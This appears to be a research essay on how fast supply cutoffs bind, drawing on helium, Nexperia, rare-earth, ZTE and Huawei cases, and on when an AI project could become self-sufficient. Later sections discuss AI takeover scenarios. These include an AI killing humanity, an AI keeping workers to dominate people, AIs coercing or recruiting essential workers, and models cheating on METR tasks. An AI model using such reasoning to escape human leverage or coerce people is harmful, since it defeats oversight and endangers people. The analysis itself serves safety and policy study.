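Outsiders who cannot switch off a project's electricity have to rely mainly on cutting off its supply of new chips. How soon a cutoff takes effect therefore also depends on chipmakers, which hold stocks of materials and parts and can look for other suppliers. Several technology companies and industries have lost supplies since 2018. Some had to stop work in less than a month, while others never did.

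A buyer that loses part of its supply makes up the difference from stock, so

*time to bind = stock ÷ (rate of use − remaining rate of supply)*

Suppose a chip factory has six weeks' stock of a gas and loses a third of its deliveries. Each week it uses one week's worth of gas and receives two-thirds of that, so its stock shrinks by a third of a week's worth. The factory can run normally for 18 weeks, or longer if it can use less gas.

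| Deliveries lost | Use unchanged | Use cut by a quarter | Use cut by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 18 weeks | 72 weeks | Never runs out |
| Two-thirds | 9 weeks | 14 weeks | 18 weeks |
| All | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 9 weeks |

Modest savings let the factory run much longer when it loses a third of its deliveries, but only two or three weeks longer when it loses all of them.

A factory can save gas by recycling more of it. Raising recovery from 80% to 90% halves what it has to buy, from 20% of its gas to 10%, which more than makes up for losing a third of deliveries. Rationing helps a factory if suppliers serve it before other customers, or if it can outbid them. Substitution can mean using a different material or buying the same one from someone else. All of these take time to arrange, and the buyer can draw on its stock in the meantime.

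A manufacturer can keep making a product only until it runs out of any one essential part. A carmaker that runs out of one type of transistor has to stop building cars, even if it has six months' supply of everything else.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Chipmakers blow helium over the backs of silicon wafers to cool them during etching. They also use it to cool EUV lithography machines and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and they have no practical substitute. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatar halted production on 2 March 2026 because of Iranian attacks, as Chan (2026) reported in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*. More strikes later that month did damage that will take years to repair. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of Qatar,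 stranding about 200 specialised helium containers in the region.

The shortage took several weeks to reach Asia, because containers filled before the attacks were still arriving. Estimates of chipmakers' helium stocks varied. A consultant quoted by Tom's Hardware thought they could store about six weeks' supply. TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026) cited reports of more than two months' stock at TSMC and about four months' in South Korea. A source at one of Samsung's helium suppliers, quoted by Deccan Herald, said that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months' worth, and another report cited by TrendForce put their stock at about six months.

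These estimates probably cover different things. Liquid helium keeps for only 35 to 48 days in a shipping container before it warms up and escapes, so the larger estimates may include helium in other forms or suppliers' stocks.

The formula gives a rough date when each stock would have run out, counting from 2 March, if nobody had replaced the Qatari helium or used less. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan was even more exposed. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare gas imports, which include helium, came from Qatar.

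| Buyer | Estimated stock | Supply lost | Stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers in general | 6 weeks | 33% | Early July |
| TSMC | At least 2 months | 88% | Mid-May or later |
| South Korea | 4 months | 65% | Early September |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, highest estimate | 6 months | 65% | December |

Reports in May and June conflicted on whether the helium shortage was affecting chipmakers. Ten weeks into the shortage, Hutcheson wrote in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* that it had not measurably affected chip sales or production. But on 9 June, Kara (2026) reported in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* that East Asian factories had used up almost all of their 60-to-90-day emergency stocks. Kara expected chipmakers to start rationing within three months, with South Korean memory hit hardest. Intel's chief executive also warned in June that helium could become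 a bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). On 25 June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that the feared shortage had never reached the industry.

Kara's arithmetic was reasonable but left out new supplies. Without them, a South Korean factory that had 60 days' stock and lost 65% of its deliveries would have run out in early June. By July, the three main chipmaking allies of the United States in Asia were each buying more helium and other noble gases from it than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). China banned helium exports that month, but it produced only 1.6% of the world's supply.

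Chip output kept growing through the autumn. The best available measure is the area of silicon delivered to chip factories, which was 13.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier and 5.1% higher than in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). Factories are unlikely to have bought so many more wafers if they couldn't process them, though they could have been stockpiling. Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026) reports that chip revenue also rose, by 24.1% in one quarter to $517.7 billion. This is weaker evidence, because higher prices could account for some of the increase.

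Qatar's supply had not recovered by then. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported on 6 November that about 30% of world supply was still missing. A chemist it interviewed had not heard of any plant shutting down, though one supplier had restricted deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota. Eight months without about 30% of the world's helium caused no visible fall in output, though output might have grown even faster with plentiful helium.

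Chipmakers could replace the missing helium because they use only about a quarter of the world's supply and can pay more than almost any other buyer. Helium accounts for less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by only about half a percentage point per quarter. Samsung and SK Hynix accepted higher prices in return for long-term contracts with two gas companies that get most of their helium from the United States. TSMC already recovered 80% to 90% of the helium it used at its leading factories.

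Suppliers also had large reserves. Petroni and Orru describe a salt cavern in Texas that the gas company Linde opened in 2025, with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet (85 million cubic metres) of helium. That much would supply the whole chip industry for nearly two years, though Linde may not have filled the cavern.

Earlier shocks had similarly small effects. TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* looked at nine supply disasters and found that, a year later, chip prices were on average 1% higher and the number of chips sold was half a percent above its longer-term average.

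The switch to American helium has given the United States more leverage over Asian chipmakers, a risk Wang (2026) pointed out in July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. But even without American and Qatari helium, about 46 million cubic metres a year would remain, almost exactly what the chip industry uses. Chipmakers would have to buy nearly all of it, including Russia's, leaving hospitals almost none for their MRI scanners.

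### Car factories that stopped within weeks

Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, that makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. These chips often cost a few cents each, and cars contain hundreds of them. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on 30 September 2025 because it feared Wingtech would move Nexperia's technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe.

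Honda stopped production at its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October. If deliveries of the missing parts had stopped completely, the stocks between Nexperia's Chinese plant and Honda's assembly line lasted 24 days. Carmakers could not just outbid other customers for replacement parts, as chipmakers did for helium, because they have to test a replacement before they can use it. Many other carmakers kept working, so 24 days is how long the cutoff took to stop production at one of the most exposed buyers, not across the whole industry.

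China began granting exemptions in November, shipments resumed, and Honda restarted the plant. The Dutch government suspended its intervention on 19 November. But Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations were still in dispute, and Honda paused plants in Japan and China around the New Year because it was short of chips again.

China's rare-earth controls took a little longer to stop factories. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers use these magnets in motors, speakers and sensors. Officials approved licences slowly, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan on 26 May, just over seven weeks after the controls began.

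The United States and China agreed in June to ease the dispute. In early July the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May, and by August Chinese magnet exports were above the previous year's level. China therefore got a concession for resuming supplies, even though its cutoff had stopped only a few factories for short periods. In October 2025 China announced wider controls, which would have required case-by-case approval for exports of rare earths used to make advanced chips. It suspended them in November, so they don't show how long a chip factory could keep running without Chinese rare earths.

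### Cutoffs aimed at one company

Cutoffs against a single company are closer to what outsiders would do to an AI project. The United States tried them against three Chinese companies, with very different results.

ZTE made phones and telecoms equipment and got an estimated 25% to 30% of its components from American companies. On 15 April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it for seven years, after finding that ZTE had lied about punishing staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE announced on 9 May that its main operations had ceased. This was 24 days after the order, the same interval as in Honda's case. ZTE could still buy most of its components, but it could not make phones without American processors and software, which it could not quickly replace.

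ZTE had known for more than a year that it could face a ban, because the ban was a suspended penalty from a settlement in March 2017, but it still depended on American suppliers. It recovered only because the US government relented. ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and the department lifted the ban on 13 July.

Fujian Jinhua was a new, state-backed company preparing to make memory chips in a factory that cost more than $5 billion. On 30 October 2018 the United States put it on the Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. Engineers from American toolmakers, who were helping to install and adjust its machines, left within days. The company's Taiwanese technology partner, UMC, also suspended their joint work. Jinhua reportedly planned to stop production by March 2019, four to five months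 after the listing. The United States kept the restriction in place, and Jinhua never became a major memory producer. In 2024 an American judge acquitted it of stealing trade secrets, the allegation that had led to the dispute.

Huawei survived a longer campaign of American restrictions. The United States put it on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, but its revenue still grew by 19% that year. The company had reportedly stockpiled up to two years' supply of its most important American chips. It also designed many of its own processors, which TSMC could still make because the American rules did not yet cover them.

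A second rule, announced on 15 May 2020, closed that gap by covering chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei but could ship chips already in production until mid-September. By the last quarter of 2020, Huawei's phone shipments were about 40% lower than a year earlier. Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. So the first restriction had little effect on the company as a whole, while the second badly damaged its phone business in five to seven months, including the four-month grace period.

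On 29 August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last shipments to it, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China by SMIC. Huawei was still behind Apple, which released a phone with a 3-nanometre processor the next month. But by 2024 Huawei's revenue was within 4% of its 2020 peak.

### What separated the fast cutoffs from the slow ones

| Case | Start | Stock | Time to bind | Recovery |
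|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | 15 April 2018 | Unknown | 24 days or less | US lifted the ban after three months |
| Fujian Jinhua | 30 October 2018 | Unknown; factory unfinished | Days to lose engineers, four to five months to halt production | Never reached its planned scale |
| Huawei, first rule | 16 May 2019 | Reportedly up to two years for key American chips | Little effect on the whole company | Not needed |
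| Huawei, second rule | 15 May 2020 | Unknown; four months to take deliveries | Five to seven months for phones | Advanced phone after three years; revenue near its peak after four |
| Rare earths | 4 April 2025 | Varied by buyer | About seven weeks at Suzuki | Exports recovered by August |
| Nexperia | 4 October 2025 | About three and a half weeks at Honda | 24 days at Honda | Shipments resumed in November, with later shortages |
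| Helium | 2 March 2026 | Six weeks to six months | Did not bind within eight months | Chip output grew throughout |

The cutoffs that stopped production within weeks removed nearly all of the buyer's supply of a part that it had little of in stock and could not quickly replace. The part's price hardly mattered. Honda stopped production because it lacked chips that cost cents, while chipmakers paid more for helium and kept producing. Chipmakers could switch from Qatari to Texan helium because both cool wafers equally well, but a car's electronics may not work safely with an untested transistor.

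Advance warning helped only the companies that used it to prepare. Huawei spent the year between the first rule and the second stockpiling, while ZTE had a similar warning and was still unprepared. Tightening restrictions in steps therefore makes outsiders' threats easier to believe but also gives a well-run project time to buy more chips.

Governments ended three of the fast cutoffs within months, so it is hard to say how long they would have kept working. ZTE, the carmakers and the magnet users might have found other suppliers within a year or two. Huawei did so after three years, helped by a large home market, a domestic chipmaker and state support, all of which a leading AI project might also have. But three years is much longer than the 18-month deadline in the earlier example, so a cutoff like Huawei's could still delay an AI project long enough to stop it from gaining a decisive strategic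 advantage.

### From a stopped factory to a slower AI project

In form, the ZTE cutoff looks the most like one against an AI project, since a government suddenly ordered suppliers to stop dealing with one named company. But ZTE assembled and sold equipment, so it had little to do once the parts ran out, whereas an AI project would still have its installed compute. Fujian Jinhua is a better guide to a project still building its first large data centre, when it has few working chips and needs suppliers' engineers to install more.

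The Nexperia and rare-earth cases show how a missing minor component could delay new servers. They are less relevant to servers already running, which need a part only when one breaks. The helium shortage is the least similar to a targeted cutoff, because nobody chose which chipmakers would lose their supplies or tried to stop them from buying elsewhere. It still suggests that restricting chipmakers' raw materials may be a poor way to slow an AI project.

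Such a squeeze would also affect the factory before it affected the project. If TSMC stopped today, processors that had already left its factories could keep deliveries going for about 16 weeks. If South Korean memory supplies stopped, deliveries could be interrupted after about eight weeks, when packagers would normally combine the memory with the processors, or later if they had memory in stock.

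If outsiders cut off a third of TSMC's helium, and TSMC had six weeks' worth in stock and no replacement, it would run short after 18 weeks. The AI project would notice about 16 weeks later, nearly eight months after the cutoff began. If the company that sells the finished chips refused to supply the project, it would avoid both delays and leave TSMC's other customers supplied.

In the 18-month example, outsiders took six months to notice, agree and act. If they then cut off helium, the project's chip deliveries would stop in about month 14. By then it would have 1.1 million chips, enough to finish the last four months' work only about 11 days late.

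## When an AI project would no longer need outside supplies

Each input has its own threshold for self-sufficiency, so a project can withstand losing one outside supply long before it can do without all of them. The thresholds below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to reach.

| What the project can do without outsiders | Cutoffs that stop mattering | Cutoffs that still matter |
|---|---|---|
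| Improve its software on the chips it has | Chip deliveries, if better software is enough to reach its goal | Power, spare parts, outside technicians |
| Maintain what it has installed | Spare parts and outside technicians | Power; chips, because dead ones still need replacing |
| Replace chips as they fail | Chip deliveries, as a way of wearing the project down | Power; machines and materials for its chip factory; chips, as a way of limiting growth |
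| Expand its computing capacity | Chips, chipmaking machines and materials | Power, if the project does not control its own |
| Grow faster than everyone else | A complete trade embargo | None; outsiders would have to use force |

The table has no row for electricity because a project can build generators at any stage. But until the project also controls its fuel supply, the host state can still cut off its power, which is the state's fastest way to put pressure on the project.

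*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar progression for machine-run industry in space. The machines would at first import precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts from Earth, then make more of these themselves, so their dependence on people would be "neither binary nor permanent".

### From better software to a chip factory

The project could reach the first threshold without new factories, through a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips and progress accelerates. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the project can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they can double the quality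 again. If doubling the effort improves the algorithms by only 50%, the next round adds 27% and the one after that 15%, so the gains soon fade. Estimates from past research are consistent with either result, though 80,000 Hours sees a good chance that the feedback is strong enough.

Even then, the project may need more hardware to use what it has invented. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats physical computing capacity as a limit on which capabilities a project can deploy. In one illustration, a project reaches human-level AI with eight times the capacity it needs, and its infrastructure continues to exceed what its software requires. A project with three-quarters of the capacity it needs would have to wait for more. The illustration also assumes that capacity keeps growing at a rate of 0.25 a year, which a chip cutoff would largely prevent. Outsiders therefore gain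 more from cutting off chips before the project has spare capacity.

A project needs technicians or robots to maintain its equipment, and workshops that can make pumps, fans and cables. Many ordinary manufacturers in a large host state could learn to make these parts, so a project is probably much closer to maintaining its own equipment than to making its own chips. Once it could do this maintenance, it would no longer risk losing half its capacity within one to four years of a parts cutoff.

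Replacing failed chips requires only a small chip factory. If 3% to 9% of chips fail each year, a project with a million chips needs 30,000 to 90,000 new ones a year to stay the same size, compared with the 600,000 a year it was receiving in the 18-month example. The replacements can also be worse than the originals. Huawei partly escaped one cutoff by using less advanced Chinese-made chips, but it remained exposed to another because Chinese chip factories still relied on foreign tools.

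Expansion is much harder, because the project needs enough of everything in the supply chain, from high-purity quartz to lithography machines and power plants. A project that could expand alone might still fall behind if the rest of the world expanded faster. Once it could outgrow everyone else without trading with them, an embargo would no longer prevent it from becoming dominant.

### If every human died

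Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR, proposed a test for complete independence in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). An AI population is *self-sufficient* if, were every human to die suddenly, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely using the chips, power plants, factories and robots already in place.

Cotra points out that the AIs would first have to keep the power on, which means repairing and eventually replacing the machines that sustain them. They could make some extra copies by shrinking their models so that more fit on each chip. When they ran out of software improvements, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build data centres. In the long run they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection from disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

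The test depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. An AI capable of running a power plant would fail it if humans still did the work and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra expects deployment to follow capability soon, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

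Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagrees. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by the magazine *Asterisk*, his median estimate for when AI becomes self-sufficient is 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Neither forecast estimates when outsiders would lose their leverage. After a supply cutoff, a project would still have its employees, along with the workers and factories of any host state that supports it. It could therefore withstand every foreign cutoff while completely failing Cotra's test. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy.

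### Hands, repairs and know-how

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra mainly blames the AI that controls them. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, especially the hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine control to pick up delicate objects reliably.

Lee's argument is probably weakest on hands. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so crude hands under skilled control can do a lot. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need to be redesigned with bigger knobs.

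Lee's argument about repairs is stronger. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be uneconomical no matter how clever it was. He also cites Starship, whose simple delivery robots already seemed to work well when he visited six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

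Manufacturing alone might not take that long. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. But the number of robots working at any time depends on how long each one lasts. A company that made 10 million a year would have about 190,000 working if each lasted a week, and 50 million if each lasted five years.

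Robots also have a supply chain that outsiders could cut. The tightest constraint Denain and Rivière found was high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Both Japanese and Chinese companies make reducers, but the world's current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A project that hoped to replace foreign workers with robots might therefore first need to import reducers. But making them does not require clean rooms or nanometre precision, so new suppliers could enter the market much more easily than in lithography.

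Lee's next objection concerns *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire on the job and never write down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies could train AIs on this knowledge, because automating chip production would be profitable, or that AIs could become good enough learners to work it out from textbooks and experiments.

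Lee doubts that profit would push companies to automate their factories, since replacing a factory's workers might not make it run much faster. Cotra replies that the larger gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. This seems right, but the companies that own the manufacturing knowledge would decide who got the AIs trained on it, so the leading AI project might not be able to run a chip factory even if TSMC had automated its own.

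Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people the last few tasks would require. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of humans. Lee says they would need tens of millions, because the tasks are scattered around the world. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, someone still has to be in Chile for the other 1%. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems also takes tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted them. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track how the number changes.

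### When machines can just barely manage

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides progress toward self-sufficiency in each sector of the economy into three milestones. At *adequacy*, machines can barely produce something without humans. At *parity*, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the humans left, as it does in chess, where a human partner only makes the computer play worse.

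No major sector has ever reached adequacy, according to Planned Obsolescence. Farmers have tractors and combine harvesters, but without human workers the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero. Cotra thought AI research was close to adequacy and might reach it within a couple of years. AI production, which covers chips, factories and power, would take longer because someone would have to install AI throughout the chain and build enough robots.

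A merely adequate supply chain could be enough to keep a project going. Suppose a supply chain that made 600,000 chips a year lost 85% of its output when the humans left. The remaining 90,000 chips a year would replace every failure in a project with a million chips if 9% failed each year. But every essential stage would have to be adequate. If the machines could do everything except repair the lithography equipment, production would eventually fall to zero.

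Outsiders might not notice when a project stopped needing outside supplies. When machines are only just able to do the work alone, people working with them are still far more productive, so nobody has a reason to hand the work over. The project could therefore leave this ability untested until a supply cutoff forced it to rely on machines alone.

Writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger uses this need for testing to argue that a sudden massacre would be a bad plan for an AI. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI kills everyone on Earth in the same second. Heninger argues that an AI that did this today would doom itself, because humans run the power plants and make the replacement parts and chips. He assumes that chips last five to seven years. They may last longer, but this hardly matters because the grid would probably fail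 much sooner without its staff.

Heninger argues that an AI that planned to learn all this work later would be gambling its survival on skills it had never tried. It could practise first, but humans would find it much easier to notice an AI running its own power grid or making semiconductors than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. He assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore wants to survive, but an AI that did not care about its own survival might kill everyone anyway.

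One commenter fairly objected that Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had overlooked partial solutions. An AI could keep the workers it needed, or take control without killing anyone. The dependence Heninger describes gives outsiders some protection against sudden extermination, but little against a project that aims to dominate people while still using their labour.

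Dependence can also influence how AI systems behave. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model many families of AI systems competing to reproduce. Systems in the same family can all fail together, and they need human help to recover. If people preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, natural selection can favour helpfulness because it makes recovery more likely. This stops working if people restore helpful and unhelpful systems alike, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

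In the same model, AIs that cannot restore themselves also cannot drive humanity to extinction, because they weaken as the human population declines. This result comes from selection over many generations, so it is weak evidence about a single project with a deliberate plan. But the condition about targeting does apply to suppliers, because if they sell to a project regardless of what it does, they give it no reason to behave well.

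### How quickly an automated economy could copy itself

Once machines could do all the work, how fast they could build more machines would determine how fast the project grew. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated that speed in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The posts use American *input-output tables* for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The posts also use other government data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out.

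The calculation looks for the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together when the economy reinvests everything it produces. If *x* lists the output of each industry, then

*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

Here *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at rate *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible *g*. Binder adds robots and computing to each industry's needs in place of human workers.

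A sector's *payback time* is how long it takes to produce enough of its own output to replace its equipment, including what it supplies indirectly through other sectors. The sector cannot grow faster than one divided by that time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these figures for current technology and for an economy that runs on solar electricity:

| Sector | Payback, current technology | Maximum growth rate per year | Payback, solar | Maximum growth rate per year |
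|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 88.6 |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 12.3 | 19 months | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19.1 | 19 days | 18.9 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 | 19 days | 19.0 |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 days | 21.9 | 17 days | 21.9 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 | 10 days | 35.6 |
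| Whole economy | | 1.15 | | 0.48 |

At a growth rate of 1.15 a year, the economy would double in about seven months (0.693/1.15 years). At 0.48 it would take about 17 months. Most individual sectors could double far faster than either if they needed only their own products, but they also need one another's. Suppose a steelworks needs one month of its own output and five months of a toolmaker's output to double its capacity, and the toolmaker needs one month of its own output and five months of the steelworks'. Each has a payback time of one month, but doubling both takes six months of output from each.

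The most important assumption is abundant robot labour. Binder assumes that AI can already do all human work and that a robot body costs $30,000. The 1.15 figure also depends on factories running around the clock and on nobody building offices or other facilities for human workers. In an earlier version of the calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* found that making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowered the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the economy would still double in a year and a half.

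Construction delays would also slow growth. The 1.15 figure apparently leaves them out, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 0.88 for the same setup with delays included, which means doubling every nine and a half months. Spending on consumption would slow growth further. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

Even if AI could do all the work, today's economy could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and roughly half as long the second time. Machinery and metal production would double within months.

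These estimates probably understate how hard it would be to become independent during a cutoff. The maximum growth rate is for a closed economy that can already make everything it needs, including lithography machines that the United States now imports. The four-year estimate assumes that existing trade continues, but a cutoff would interrupt it.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production would be the bottleneck because of its complexity and long lead times. Binder, who had not investigated the question in detail, replied that chips account for only a small share of the equipment the economy would need, and that building more factories could make up for the delays. But a shortage of a part that makes up a small share of the cost can still stop production, as it did at Honda. A later *AI Industrial Explosion* post acknowledges that chips, robots and vehicles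 might limit growth more than energy does.

Better technology could greatly speed up energy production. The same post describes a solar system made of thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground, with iron-air batteries for the night. It would last only a year, but in about ten days it could generate the energy needed to make it, even with 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this. Allowing for factories and delays, the energy supply could double every 9 to 23 days, depending on the design.

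This limit applies only to energy. The design relies on solar materials that nobody yet produces at scale, and it allows for decades of engineering advances. With current technology, even free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would limit growth. So the whole economy could double in weeks only if every other essential industry also became much faster.

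An automated economy would not need to grow that fast to become dominant. If it started with 1% of world output and doubled every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, it would produce more than everyone else combined after about seven years.

### Workers who are hired, persuaded or coerced

A project does not need to replace human workers if it can get them to work for it. Cotra notes that AIs could manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, and that AIs might take over the world and keep control while still relying on human labour. Most projects could more easily pay people to do the work.

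AI could also make those workers more productive before capable robots exist. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In their estimate, more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and more people doing manual work would double it again. Forethought expects people to help build the first advanced general-purpose robots, with AIs designing the robots and managing the workers.

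These gains would help a project with a friendly host state to build power plants and make ordinary parts at home. They would help less with chips, because many of the people with the necessary experience work for foreign suppliers. Heninger argues that because the relevant workers are spread across the world, an AI would find it much harder to enslave or persuade all of them than a small, selected group. Their governments can also make them stop working with a company, as Fujian Jinhua found when it lost its American engineers.

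Workers can keep some leverage even when machines do nearly everything. Binder argues that if humans had to do only one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people could move from the other 19 tasks. But if the remaining workers refused to do an essential task, production could still stop unless the project persuaded, replaced or forced them.

Recruiting or coercing essential workers becomes easier as their number falls. Cotra worries most about the point when AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, because a few willing defectors or coerced workers might then be enough. A project under a cutoff would not yet have the power over Taiwan or the Netherlands that it would need to coerce engineers there. But it could hire them if it had money and somewhere for them to work, and it could do so before outsiders had agreed on what to do.

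## Comparing the time for a cutoff to bind with the speed of AI progress

A power cutoff can bind within days, while a parts cutoff may take one to four years to halve a project's installed compute. Outsiders also need time to notice, agree and act. To judge whether a cutoff would bind in time, they need to know how far the project will get in the meantime. Measures of AI progress grow at different rates, and some have no doubling time, though people often estimate progress from a single one, such as four months.

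### What each measure counts

The best-known doubling time comes from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it would complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, has the agent try each one six times, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner, since agents are usually several times faster than people. It also can't do every two-hour job. METR's tasks mostly involve software and come with clear instructions, and agents do worse on messier work.

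Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current doubling time as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The latest horizon is much less certain than the trend. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). At the current doubling time, the gap between those figures equals about 19 months of progress, which is longer than the 18-month deadline in the earlier example. By October, METR had published no horizons for the leading models released after Sol.

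The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses a similar measure for hacking, but requires an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised this to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, and Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. Outsiders planning a 12-month response would have expected the horizon to grow 2.8-fold before the cutoff took effect if they used the November estimate, and 5.9-fold if they used the February one.

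The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. On trend, the best score would have been 168, so the model arrived about five months ahead of trend. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's scores can change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and Epoch AI later listed the model at 169.

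The index has no doubling time because its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. A model that scored 174 would not be twice as capable as one that scored 87. A single score also hides differences between fields, such as the 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering that Lee gave GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

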